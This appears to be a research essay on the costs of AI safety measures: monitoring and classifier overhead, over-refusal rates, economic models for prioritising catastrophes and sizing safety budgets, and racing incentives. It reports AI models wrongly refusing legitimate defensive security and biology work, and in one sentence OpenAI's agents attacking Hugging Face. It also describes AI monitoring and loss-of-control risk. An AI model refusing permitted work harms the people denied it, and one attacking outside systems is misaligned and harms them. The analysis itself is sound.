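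The compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring system, roughly 20 per cent, is an incomplete measure of the resources it needs. OpenAI notes that the overhead varies substantially between workloads, and the system also requires staff time. Detectors that use little compute check every token (a short piece of text) the model produces and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators that use more. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If false alarms are common, on-call staff time could be a more serious limit than compute.

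### What deployed safeguards have cost

The best-documented costs are those of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, programs that scan conversations for dangerous content, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that used so much compute and refused so many harmless questions that it might not have been practical to deploy. An updated version added 23.7 per cent to the compute needed to run the model. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 refusals, which is too few to be statistically significant. The research paper, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), attributes part of the saving in compute to building the classifiers from a smaller model.

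*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that these costs still limited how far Anthropic could deploy the system. The team's first change was a classifier that reads each answer together with the question. It gave better protection but used about 50 per cent more compute than the earlier system.

The team then split the work into two stages. A small classifier, which uses about a third as much compute as the main one, checks every exchange and passes on roughly a tenth of them for a full check. Together, the two stages use about 43% of the compute needed to fully check everything (33% + 10%). Newer models and other improvements brought the total down to less than a fifth of what the single classifier used. Finally, the team replaced the first stage with a probe, a simple detector that reuses calculations the model makes while writing its answer, which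 cut compute by another factor of eight.

| Version | Approximate extra compute |
|---|---|
| Updated 2025 system | 24% |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 36% |
| Two stages | 7% |
| Two stages with probes | 1% |

The two middle figures come from applying the reported ratios to the 2025 system, and they are rough because the classifiers guarded different models. The last figure is Anthropic's own estimate for traffic to Claude Opus 4, given in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final system flagged 0.05 per cent of harmless queries. Cunningham and colleagues call this a shadow deployment, which usually means the system runs in the background without blocking anyone.

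Anthropic's testers also found fewer serious weaknesses in the final system than in its predecessors, so the savings don't seem to have come from weaker protection. However, all these figures come from the company that built the classifiers, and they cover only one group of hazards. Twenty independent filters with the 2025 system's refusal rate would together refuse about 7.3 per cent of harmless requests, compared with about 1 per cent at the newer rate. But if each filter needed an extra 1 per cent of compute, the twenty would still need an extra 20 per cent in total.

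Anthropic accepted much greater drawbacks when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked the model from answering almost all biology queries at launch and sent them to a less capable model. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports the company's forecast that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions would trigger such a switch, and describes an immunologist who set off the safeguards by using standard cancer terminology.

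Low averages like these can hide heavy burdens on particular groups. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, examined 2,390 legitimate requests to AI models from students defending computer systems in a sanctioned competition. The models refused 12.2 per cent of the requests outright. They refused 43.8 per cent of requests to help harden a system against attack and 34.3 per cent of requests to analyse malware, but none of the requests to analyse logs. Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused. The students' requests are not typical of ordinary traffic, so the 12.2 per cent is not an estimate of the general refusal rate. But the results suggest that filters often wrongly refuse the same people, which keeps the overall rate low while making the product nearly useless for some of them.

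Refusals can also drive away a developer's customers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards. Independent tests suggest a smaller loss of performance on a more general mix of work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, in a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it handled itself, and 22.0 per cent overall when tasks diverted to the weaker model were included. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the difference is only a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance.

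OpenAI has published less about its false refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the model's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no direct connection to cybersecurity, and that they will cause more friction at launch than the company ultimately intends. It doesn't give a rate of false refusals. The release also slipped by "a certain number of weeks", a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), partly because of extra safety work and partly because of the pause after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

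### Before calling a cost materially limiting

Before a developer rejects a measure because it takes too many resources, it should identify what the measure would displace. A measure that uses only idle processors may displace nothing. If the measure would displace other safety work, the developer can compare how much risk each reduces. If it would displace product work, comparing risk reduction isn't enough, because the developer is then deciding how large its safety budget should be.

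People outside the company may also lose benefits. When a cyber filter refuses to help someone secure a hospital's network, part of what is lost is safety, and the developer should subtract that from the safety the filter adds. Campbell's results suggest this correction could be large for some filters.

The developer should then ask whether it can get more of the scarce resource. If it could hire outside evaluators for the 80 hours in the earlier example at $150 an hour, the measure would cost $12,000, plus the time needed to brief them, and would not have to displace 16 units of risk reduction. The developer loses no more by using a resource than it would by buying a replacement. If a company treats its evaluators' time as very scarce but won't pay for more of it, the shortage results from its own spending decision.

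Adding staff to one area may take them away from another. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before the model's launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards by transferring people from other teams. This shows that a developer can enlarge a specialist group within weeks. How much the transfer set back other work depends on what those people had been doing, which the company does not describe. If they had been testing for loss of control, the transfer only moved the shortage from one risk to another.

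Finally, the developer should ask whether a measure is likely to need less compute or cause fewer false alarms over time. The extra compute for Anthropic's classifiers fell from about 24 per cent to about 1 per cent in roughly a year, so a developer that had permanently rejected them in early 2025 would have relied on a figure that was soon out of date. False alarms can fall quickly too. Two months after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic rewrote its biology filter's rules, retrained the filter and cut diverted biology requests by about 85 per cent in its own tests, though professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology remained blocked. A developer that judges a measure too burdensome today should therefore set a date to review it.

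The costs of safety measures can rise as well as fall. The classifier that read questions and answers together was more expensive than the system before it. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after the US government had lifted export controls on the model, it added a cyber classifier that flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic said less capable models could already do what the classifier was designed to block, so the direct gain in safety may have been small. Reducing costs also takes time from specialists who could have worked on something else.

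Work can still be worth doing when the limit it runs into is real on all three counts. Suppose the proposed work on mass manipulation needs 30 evaluator-hours, nobody can supply more hours this month, and no faster method is in sight. If each hour would otherwise achieve 0.2 units of risk reduction, the work displaces 6 units. The developer should do it if it would achieve 9 units and postpone it if it would achieve 4, however many other hazards are equally bad.

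## Economic models: why large risks cannot be judged one at a time

Shadow prices show what a measure displaces, but a developer also needs to know what the measure is worth. That can depend on what happens to other hazards, even when the hazards have separate causes and no measure works against more than one of them. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) studies how a society should choose which disasters to avert when each is large enough to change how rich the society is, such as pandemics, nuclear terrorism and climate change. It finds that a society may do best to leave some catastrophes alone, even if averting any one of them alone would be worth more than it costs. The model assumes that a whole society pays and that people survive every catastrophe, so the result needs adjusting before a single AI developer can use it.

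### Willingness to pay and background risk

Martin and Pindyck measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by society's willingness to pay, which is the largest share of its consumption that it would permanently give up to remove the risk. They measure the cost in the same way, as the share that society would have to give up.

Willingness to pay depends on how much more a loss hurts people who are already poor. Economists call this relative risk aversion, η. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone who consumes half as much, and if η is 4, it is worth sixteen times as much. Studies in finance and macroeconomics usually put η between 2 and 5.

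Suppose that society consumes 1 unit today and expects to consume 1 unit at a later date, but two catastrophes are certain to strike before then. Each halves later consumption, so together they would cut it to a quarter. Averting either one takes 35 per cent of consumption, both today and later. If η is 2 and people care equally about both dates, welfare is

−(1 ÷ consumption today + 1 ÷ later consumption)

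The results are negative, and a number closer to zero is better:

- avert neither: −(1/1 + 1/0.25) = −5
- avert one: −(1/0.65 + 1/0.325) ≈ −4.62
- avert both: −(1/0.4225 + 1/0.4225) ≈ −4.73

Averting both is better than averting neither, but society does best by averting exactly one. The catastrophes are identical, so it doesn't matter which.

An ordinary cost-benefit test would miss this. Facing both catastrophes, society would pay 40 per cent of its consumption to avert either one, which is more than the 35 per cent it costs. But it would pay only 60 per cent to avert both, not 80. After paying 40 per cent to avert the first, it would pay at most another 20 points to avert the second. That is a third of its remaining consumption, which is less than the 35 per cent that averting the second would cost.

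Society would also pay a third if it had only ever faced one catastrophe. The rise from 33 to 40 per cent comes from background risk, the danger from catastrophes that society has not averted. Background risk makes people poorer on average, so a further catastrophe has less to destroy, but each unit it destroys matters more to them. The greater value of each unit outweighs the smaller loss whenever η is above 1. Each catastrophe therefore makes the other more worth averting, and averting one weakens the case for averting the other.

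### Benefits add, costs multiply

In Martin and Pindyck's full model, consumption grows steadily except when catastrophes strike. They strike at random, can happen more than once, and permanently cut consumption by an uncertain fraction. To compare projects, Martin and Pindyck convert willingness to pay, w, and cost, τ, into units of utility:

- B = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1
- K = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1

K is the proportional loss of utility from paying for the project, and B is the proportional loss if society paid the most it was willing to. When η is 2, K simplifies to τ/(1 − τ) and B to w/(1 − w).

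The benefits add because independent catastrophes each contribute a separate term to the formula for welfare, so averting two of them is worth B₁ + B₂. The costs multiply because each payment comes out of what the earlier ones left, and losses hurt more as people get poorer. A payment of 35 per cent has a K of 0.54 when η is 2, but two such payments together have a K of 1.37, which is more than twice as much. Society should therefore choose the set of catastrophes, S, that maximises

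(1 + the sum of B over S) ÷ (the product of (1 + K) over S)

Averting nothing scores 1. (The two-period example needs its own welfare formula, because its catastrophes strike once at a known date and their B's don't add exactly. The B for averting both is 1.5, while the separate B's sum to 1.33.)

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to one large catastrophe and two smaller ones, with η at 2. Averting the large one costs a third of consumption and is worth half (K = 0.5, B = 1). Averting each of the smaller ones costs 20 per cent of consumption and is worth 37.5 per cent (K = 0.25, B = 0.6).

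| Society averts | Score |
|---|---|
| One smaller catastrophe | 1.6 ÷ 1.25 = 1.28 |
| The large catastrophe | 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33 |
| The large one and one smaller one | 2.6 ÷ 1.875 = 1.39 |
| Both smaller ones | 2.2 ÷ 1.5625 = 1.41 |
| All three | 3.2 ÷ 2.344 = 1.37 |

A society that started with the most valuable project would avert the large catastrophe, then one of the two smaller ones, and then stop, because averting the other as well would lower its score. It would miss the best choice, which is to avert both smaller catastrophes but not the large one.

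Ranking projects by benefit per unit of cost, as in the simple budget problem, happens to work here but can fail. In another of their examples, one catastrophe has a B of 8 and a K of 0.4, and the other a B of 36 and a K of 4. The first catastrophe's ratio of B to K is more than twice the second's (20 against 9), but society does better by averting only the second (37 ÷ 5 = 7.4) than by averting only the first (9 ÷ 1.4 = 6.4) or both (45 ÷ 7 = 6.4). The only general method is to compare every possible set of catastrophes to avert, and with just eight catastrophes there are already 256 sets.

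If society has already decided to avert catastrophe 1, averting catastrophe 2 is worthwhile only if

B₂ ÷ K₂ > 1 + B₁

Suppose that η is 3 and society would pay 60 per cent to avert the first catastrophe and 20 per cent to avert the second, and that averting the second would cost 10 per cent. The second catastrophe's benefit-cost ratio, measured in utility, is about 2.4, but it would have to exceed 6.25 to justify averting both. This threshold rises with the benefit of averting the first catastrophe, because that benefit makes later losses easier to bear. It does not depend on the cost of averting the first.

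Some ordinary rules still apply. Society should never avert a catastrophe when doing so costs more than it is willing to pay, and if averting any one catastrophe is worth more than it costs, society should avert at least one. The model therefore doesn't support ignoring every hazard on the grounds that they are all equally bad.

### Many small catastrophes

Small projects can interact in the same way if there are enough of them. Martin and Pindyck consider a large number of identical catastrophes, each of which society would pay 2 per cent of consumption to avert at a cost of 1.5 per cent. Every project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the best number to avert is

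1 ÷ ln(1 + K) − 1 ÷ B

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Risk aversion (η) | B | K | Number to avert | Total share of consumption given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 17 | 23% |
| 3 | 0.041 | 0.031 | 9 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.062 | 0.046 | 6 | 9% |

(The paper prints K as 0.031 for a risk aversion of 4, which is the value for 3. Its own formula gives 0.046, and that yields the 6 it reports.)

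When η is 2, averting 50 of these catastrophes would leave society worse off than averting none. In an earlier draft, Martin and Pindyck (2014) explain that some limit is inevitable because, if there were enough such catastrophes, averting all of them would use up almost everything people consume. The twenty small precautions that together slow a developer's work follow a similar pattern.

Averting many small catastrophes can also make a large one not worth averting. Suppose that η is 4 and society faces many small catastrophes, and that averting each one is worth 1 per cent of consumption and costs 0.5 per cent. Under Martin and Pindyck's rule, a large catastrophe that costs 5 per cent to avert is then worth averting only if society would pay more than about 8.7 per cent to avert it. Without the small ones, the threshold would be 5 per cent. This is a reason to drop a large project in favour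 of many small ones, but only if the small ones are really worth twice what they cost.

### Seven real catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck also applied their rule to seven catastrophes, using rough estimates of how often each would strike, how much damage it would do and what averting it would cost.

| Catastrophe | Cost | Willingness to pay, η = 2 | Avert? | Willingness to pay, η = 4 | Avert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
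| Major pandemic | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

Averting any one of the seven catastrophes on its own is worth more than it costs, whether risk aversion (η) is 2 or 4, but society should avert only five of them when η is 2 and four when η is 4. When η is 4, the amounts that society would pay to avert each catastrophe separately add up to about 91 per cent of consumption, but it would pay only 44 per cent to avert all seven together.

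As risk aversion rises, climate catastrophe overtakes bioterrorism as a priority. The assumed climate catastrophe has a probability of about 0.4 per cent a year and cuts consumption by 20 per cent on average. Bioterrorism is ten times as likely but cuts consumption by 3 per cent. A more risk-averse society gives much more weight to the rare, severe loss. Two developers could therefore agree on all the probabilities and costs and still choose different hazards, because they disagree about the level of risk aversion, η, which is partly a value judgement.

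The inputs are too uncertain to guide policy directly, and Martin and Pindyck call them speculative and largely illustrative. Their frequency for nuclear terrorism, for example, is roughly the average of two estimates, 7 per cent and 0.5 per cent a year. They also assumed that bioterrorism was unlikely to kill large numbers of people. AI developers worry about the opposite case, in which a model helps someone make a pathogen that spreads widely. Such an attack would be more like the major pandemic, which society should avert at both levels of risk aversion.

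### When ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough

Society can judge each project separately if the total benefit of all the projects is small, because adding and multiplying then give almost the same answer. The example of the 17 catastrophes shows that it isn't enough for each project to be small. Separate judgements also work if η is exactly 1, or if costs and benefits both affect consumption's growth rate rather than its level. Martin and Pindyck consider growth-rate costs much less realistic, though.

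The interaction also applies when risks are only partly reduced. Cutting a catastrophe's frequency by a fraction p gives a benefit of p × B, and the rest of the rule stays the same. If each further reduction is harder than the last, society should reduce every risk somewhat, but by less than if it considered that risk alone.

### Terminal catastrophes

After a terminal catastrophe, such as human extinction, no later loss or gain counts. Martin and Pindyck's model can't handle such an event, because when η is above 1, welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Even their climate catastrophe causes this problem once η reaches 5, because it has a small chance of destroying almost everything.

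For terminal risks, people mainly care whether any catastrophe happens at all. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, therefore multiply the chances of surviving each independent risk. Suppose that humanity faces two risks, each with a 50 per cent chance of causing extinction:

- remove neither: 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent chance of survival
- remove one: 1 × 0.5 = 50 per cent
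- remove both: 1 × 1 = 100 per cent

Averting the first extinction risk adds 25 percentage points to the chance of survival, and averting the second adds 50. Each success therefore makes the next more valuable, whereas averting one of Martin and Pindyck's catastrophes makes the next less worth averting. Conversely, a high background risk makes it less valuable to avert any one cause of extinction, because another is likely to kill the people saved.

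This also changes which risk should get the next dollar. Elga and colleagues compare two catastrophes, one that humanity has a 4 per cent chance of surviving and one that it has a 40 per cent chance of surviving. Raising the first figure to 9 per cent is better than raising the second to 80 per cent, because the chance of surviving both is then 3.6 per cent (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2 per cent (4% × 80%).

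They show that the best division of a budget depends on humanity's chance of surviving each risk, divided by the risk's addressability, which is how much a given amount of money would raise that chance. Risks with a lower ratio should get more money. Suppose that humanity has a 45 per cent chance of surviving one risk and a 60 per cent chance of surviving another, and that spending the whole budget on either risk would add 30 percentage points to that chance. The best plan spends three-quarters of the budget on the first risk, which brings both chances to 67.5 per cent and overall survival to 45.6 per cent. In this case, the simple rule of dividing the money evenly does almost as well, with overall survival at 45 per cent.

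The interaction between risks matters less when the risks are small. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90 and 99 per cent, a small increase in the first is worth only 10 per cent more than an equal increase in the second. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Elga agreed that the interaction makes very little difference when all risks are very close to zero, and noted that the philosopher Toby Ord makes the same point in an appendix to *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk.

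Ord's estimates suggest that the effect is small. He puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, with roughly ten percentage points coming from AI whose goals conflict with ours. If the AI risk is independent of the others and all of them are terminal, removing it would raise the chance of survival from 83.3 to 92.6 per cent, a gain of 9.3 points. If people had already removed every other risk, the gain would be 10 points. The 0.7-point difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. Ord intends them only to show the right order of magnitude, according to a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*.

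For people who think AI is very likely to cause extinction, the interaction between risks can determine which one they should work on. *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* gives an example in which AI has a 90 per cent chance of ending the world and a biological catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance. Reducing the AI risk by a given amount then raises the overall chance of survival nine times as much as reducing the biological risk by the same amount. Someone would therefore have to be nine times as effective at reducing the biological risk to justify working on it.

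The value of reducing a risk now also depends on later risks. In a simple model on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, the philosopher David Thorstad assumes that every century has the same risk of extinction and the same value if humanity reaches it. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then gains a tenth of one century's value, whether that risk is 1 per cent or 50 per cent. When the risk is higher, a one-tenth cut lowers the chance of extinction this century by more, but the expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel out. They would not cancel if people expected the risk to fall in later centuries.

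### Which pattern fits which AI hazard

Society can recover from most cyberattacks, frauds and manipulation campaigns. Their harms simply add up when they are small, and follow Martin and Pindyck's pattern when they are large enough to make a whole society poorer. Extinction caused by loss of control is terminal, and so is a permanent AI takeover if people could never recover anything of value afterwards.

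Some hazards belong to both groups. A pathogen made with a model's help might kill 3 per cent of the population or, much less probably, everyone. Loss of control might damage a computer network or end humanity. A developer should estimate the risk of each outcome separately, because a measure that prevents the smaller disaster may do nothing against the larger one.

Terminal risk also slightly reduces the value of preventing recoverable harm. If there is a 5 per cent chance that humanity will not survive the next decade, a measure that prevents cyberattacks in the decade after that loses 5 per cent of its expected benefit. A reduction of that size is rarely enough to change a developer's priorities.

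### Correlated hazards

AI hazards often share causes, such as the theft of a model's weights or a flaw in training that makes several kinds of failure more likely. For terminal risks, such connections can greatly change what a single success achieves. Take two risks with a 50 per cent chance each:

| How the risks are related | Survival if people remove neither | Remove one | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
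| Independent | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Always happen together | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Never happen together | 0% | 50% | 100% |

If the two risks always occur together, removing only one achieves nothing, because the other still occurs whenever the first would have. A developer should then look for a measure that addresses their common cause.

For recoverable catastrophes, the same correlation makes removing the first one more valuable. Suppose that each of two catastrophes has a 50 per cent chance of halving consumption at a single date, and that η is 2. If they are independent, removing one raises expected welfare by 0.75. If they always happen together, removing one raises it by 1, because the two would always have struck together and cut consumption by three-quarters. Removing the other then adds 0.5 in either case.

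Martin and Pindyck also consider a policy that averts two catastrophes at once. They treat them as one catastrophe with the combined frequency, so society gets both benefits but pays only once. On their figures, when η is 4, averting bioterrorism separately is not worthwhile, but a single policy that averted both bioterrorism and nuclear terrorism at a cost of 3 per cent of consumption easily would be.

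### When a company pays

Even a very large developer's safety budget is a tiny share of what a society consumes, and one developer can usually remove only a small part of a risk. If its filters cut the frequency of major pandemics by 1 per cent, the benefit is 1 per cent of B, or about 0.002 when η is 2. This raises the benefit that the developer's next project needs to be worthwhile by only 0.2 per cent. A single developer can therefore usually add up the benefits of its measures against recoverable hazards, as long as the measures don't overlap. But it should account for background risk when it estimates those benefits, since a pandemic does more harm to a society that other disasters have already made poorer.

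The developer's own costs can still compound, but the shadow prices of its resources capture this better than society's risk aversion does. Martin and Pindyck's rule is more relevant to a government whose regulations would slow the whole industry. If AI drove much of a country's future growth, those regulations together could change how rich the country becomes.

A company may also face terminal risks of its own, because it can go bankrupt. Suppose two independent hazards each have a 50 per cent chance of causing a scandal that would destroy the company. Fixing one raises its chance of surviving these hazards from 25 to 50 per cent, while fixing the other as well raises it to 100 per cent. Its owners may therefore see little reason to pay for the first fix unless they can also afford the second. For the public, whose losses from the two hazards may simply add up, the first fix could be worth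 just as much as the second. A developer that values safety measures by their effect on its own survival could therefore reject one whose benefit to everyone else is well above its cost.

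## Economic models: how large the safety budget should be

When a developer says it lacks the resources for a safety measure, the shortage may result from its own decision, as with the release date in the opening case. If its safety team has used up its 5 per cent of the company's compute, the company has chosen to use the other 95 per cent for something else. Several recent economic models address how much is worth spending on safety and who should bear the cost.

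### What a society should be willing to spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), starts from the value of about $10 million that US government agencies place on a life when they set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones also points to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. The United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in lost economic activity to limit it, and many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

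The right budget also depends on whether the spending works. In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. At the best division

share of income spent on safety ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. Jones first uses deliberately low figures of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1 per cent for the risk and 180 years for the value of life. Their product is 0.018, or about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

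Jones's fuller calculation gives a much larger budget. The baseline risk is again 1 per cent, but spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Society should then spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. If the risk is 0.5 per cent, the figure falls to 8.3 per cent. Jones also drew the uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges. The best budget averaged more than 8 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in most cases, even though he gave no weight to future generations.

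Effectiveness is the hardest of these inputs to defend, because nobody knows how much extinction risk a given sum would remove. With Jones's other baseline values, his formula gives an optimal budget of zero if spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 15 per cent of the removable risk. He accepts that society should spend nothing when the risk is low and the available methods are ineffective. In an interview for Stanford's business school, he told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

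Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general, even without considering the distant future. Both arguments concern what a society should spend, rather than what a single developer should. One per cent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion a year.

### Taking compute from customers or from research

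Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, brings the question down to one developer. He models a "takeoff period" of 18 months, which begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The developer's compute doubles every six months and has three uses, with these shares if nobody intervenes:

- capability research, which makes models more powerful: 50 per cent
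- safety research: 5 per cent
- serving customers: 45 per cent

A regulator wants to reduce the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI, but accepts two limits. Customers must not lose more than 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about 2.1 months' worth. No level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could then overtake the developer.

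If the extra compute for safety work comes from customers, their share of compute falls from 45 to 35.2 per cent and the safety share rises from 5 to 14.8 per cent. Customers lose 22 per cent of their compute but only 11.5 per cent of the value of their services, because Gan assumes each extra unit of compute is worth less to them than the one before. Safety research also has diminishing returns, so nearly tripling its compute speeds up learning by only about 36 per cent.

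| Plan | Probability of catastrophe, higher assumption | Lower assumption |
|---|---|---|
| No extra safety compute | 75% | 25% |
| Constant safety share of 14.8% | 58% | 16% |
| Large safety share early, falling to 5% | 51% | 14% |

Customers lose the same amount under the last two plans. The third plan starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research. It does better because knowledge gained early reduces all the later danger, and because customers lose less when the developer has less compute and weaker models to offer them.

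The developer could instead take the compute from capability research. This gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives, although the developer also spends longer at each dangerous level. In Gan's baseline, a unit of safety compute taken from research still reduces the danger by 25 per cent more than a unit taken from customers.

But customers still have to wait longer for better models and for the end of the takeoff, when capability research no longer needs half the compute and the developer can offer that compute to them. Each percentage point taken from research delays the end of the takeoff by about three days.

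How much customers lose from this delay depends on how much of the freed compute they could use. If they could use all of it, their share would jump to 95 per cent when the takeoff ended, and they would lose more by postponing that jump than by giving up compute now. If they could use none of it, capability research would be the better source. Customers are the better source if they could use more than 63.5 per cent of all compute after the takeoff. Below that share, research should contribute as well.

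The threshold is sensitive to the inputs. If capability research starts with more than 64 per cent of compute, taking compute from research sacrifices less value than taking it from customers, however much customers could use. Gan calculates that Anthropic was above that level in the first half of 2026, though his figure also counts free users and the company's internal use. At the baseline budget, the choice of source hardly matters, because letting the regulator cut research as well improves the best result by less than one percentage point, while moving safety work earlier improves it by almost seven.

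### How much a larger budget buys

Gan takes the limit on lost services as given, but he shows what happens when it rises. These are his best plans when customers could use all the freed compute and the regulator may also cut research:

| Services that customers give up | Probability of catastrophe | Reduction per extra percentage point given up |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | – |
| 11.5% | 51% | 2.1 points |
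| 34.5% | 34% | 0.7 points |
| 69.1% | 21% | 0.4 points |

Jones's method gives a rough idea of whether the first step is worthwhile. If losing control of AI would kill everyone and each life is valued at $10 million, reducing the risk by 24 percentage points is worth $2.4 million per person. The 11-point reduction under the lower assumption is worth $1.1 million. Losing 2.1 months of AI services would cost only about $15,000 per person, even if those services made up the whole of today's US economy, so society should accept that loss for a reduction in risk of as little as 0.15 percentage points. The largest budget in the table still leaves a one in five chance of catastrophe, which raises the separate question of whether a developer may continue an activity it cannot make safe.

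Gan's percentages depend on risks he assumed. The 75 per cent comes from an example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from a group that forecasts AI development. In the same example, careful regulation lowers the risk to 40 per cent. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk by the same amount, which means he assumed much of the benefit. If safety research is only a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers are unchanged, the probability of catastrophe is 98 per cent without extra safety compute and 97 per cent with a constant share of about 14.5 per cent. The paper is a single-author preprint. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the simulation code, and says he checked all of it.

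The model's greatest limitation for a developer facing several hazards is that it includes only one, loss of control. Suppose the original 5 per cent of compute all went to that hazard, and half of the enlarged safety share had to go to biological misuse and cyberattacks. Learning about control would then speed up by about 11 per cent instead of 36. Gan's results therefore support a larger safety budget but can't show how to divide it among hazards. They also cover only compute, and more compute would not help a developer whose main shortage was expert reviewers.

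### Why competing developers may spend too little

A safer model benefits everyone, but a developer that invests in safety may fall behind its rivals. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that could perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. They find that dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives.

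Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Below that size, they expect to gain from it. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the danger depends on which side of the critical size the market is on. A developer in a race above that size may be right that it can't afford more safety work alone, even if all the developers together could. The researchers conclude that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and cautious public developers could each help in some circumstances.

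Competition can also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms sometimes release AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but sometimes hold back to free-ride on what their rivals learn. *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. This is plausible for failures that customers notice, such as a model ignoring instructions, but less so for a pathogen or a loss of control, because most victims would not be customers who could switch to a competitor.

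### Minimum shares for safety

If a rule applied to every developer, none would fall behind the others by obeying it. The AI Futures Project proposes that the US government require AI companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 per cent for capability research. It is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate software engineering. Before then, it recommends trying a minimum of 5 to 20 per cent for safety research.

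Gan mentions two earlier safety targets. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, and in 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of all compute and the second is a share of research and development budgets. In Gan's starting allocation, a third of research compute would be only about 18 per cent of all compute, because customers use much of the rest.

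However, a company could meet its target with work that also makes its models more powerful. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is safety research, but it also improves the product. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability, and doubts that a regulator, who knows less than the company, could separate the two. In its projections, it assumes that the safety compute would advance capability as much as spending another 5 per cent of compute directly on capability research, which would double the amount of capability research the rule was supposed to allow.

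The group would make companies publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. However, a company might keep its most advanced code out of its safety experiments, which would make them less relevant to its real models. The group would therefore allow some exceptions and start with a minimum of about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it for capability research. Work on some hazards might need the exceptions most because it is riskier to publish. For example, a paper on how people get past a biology filter could help an attacker.

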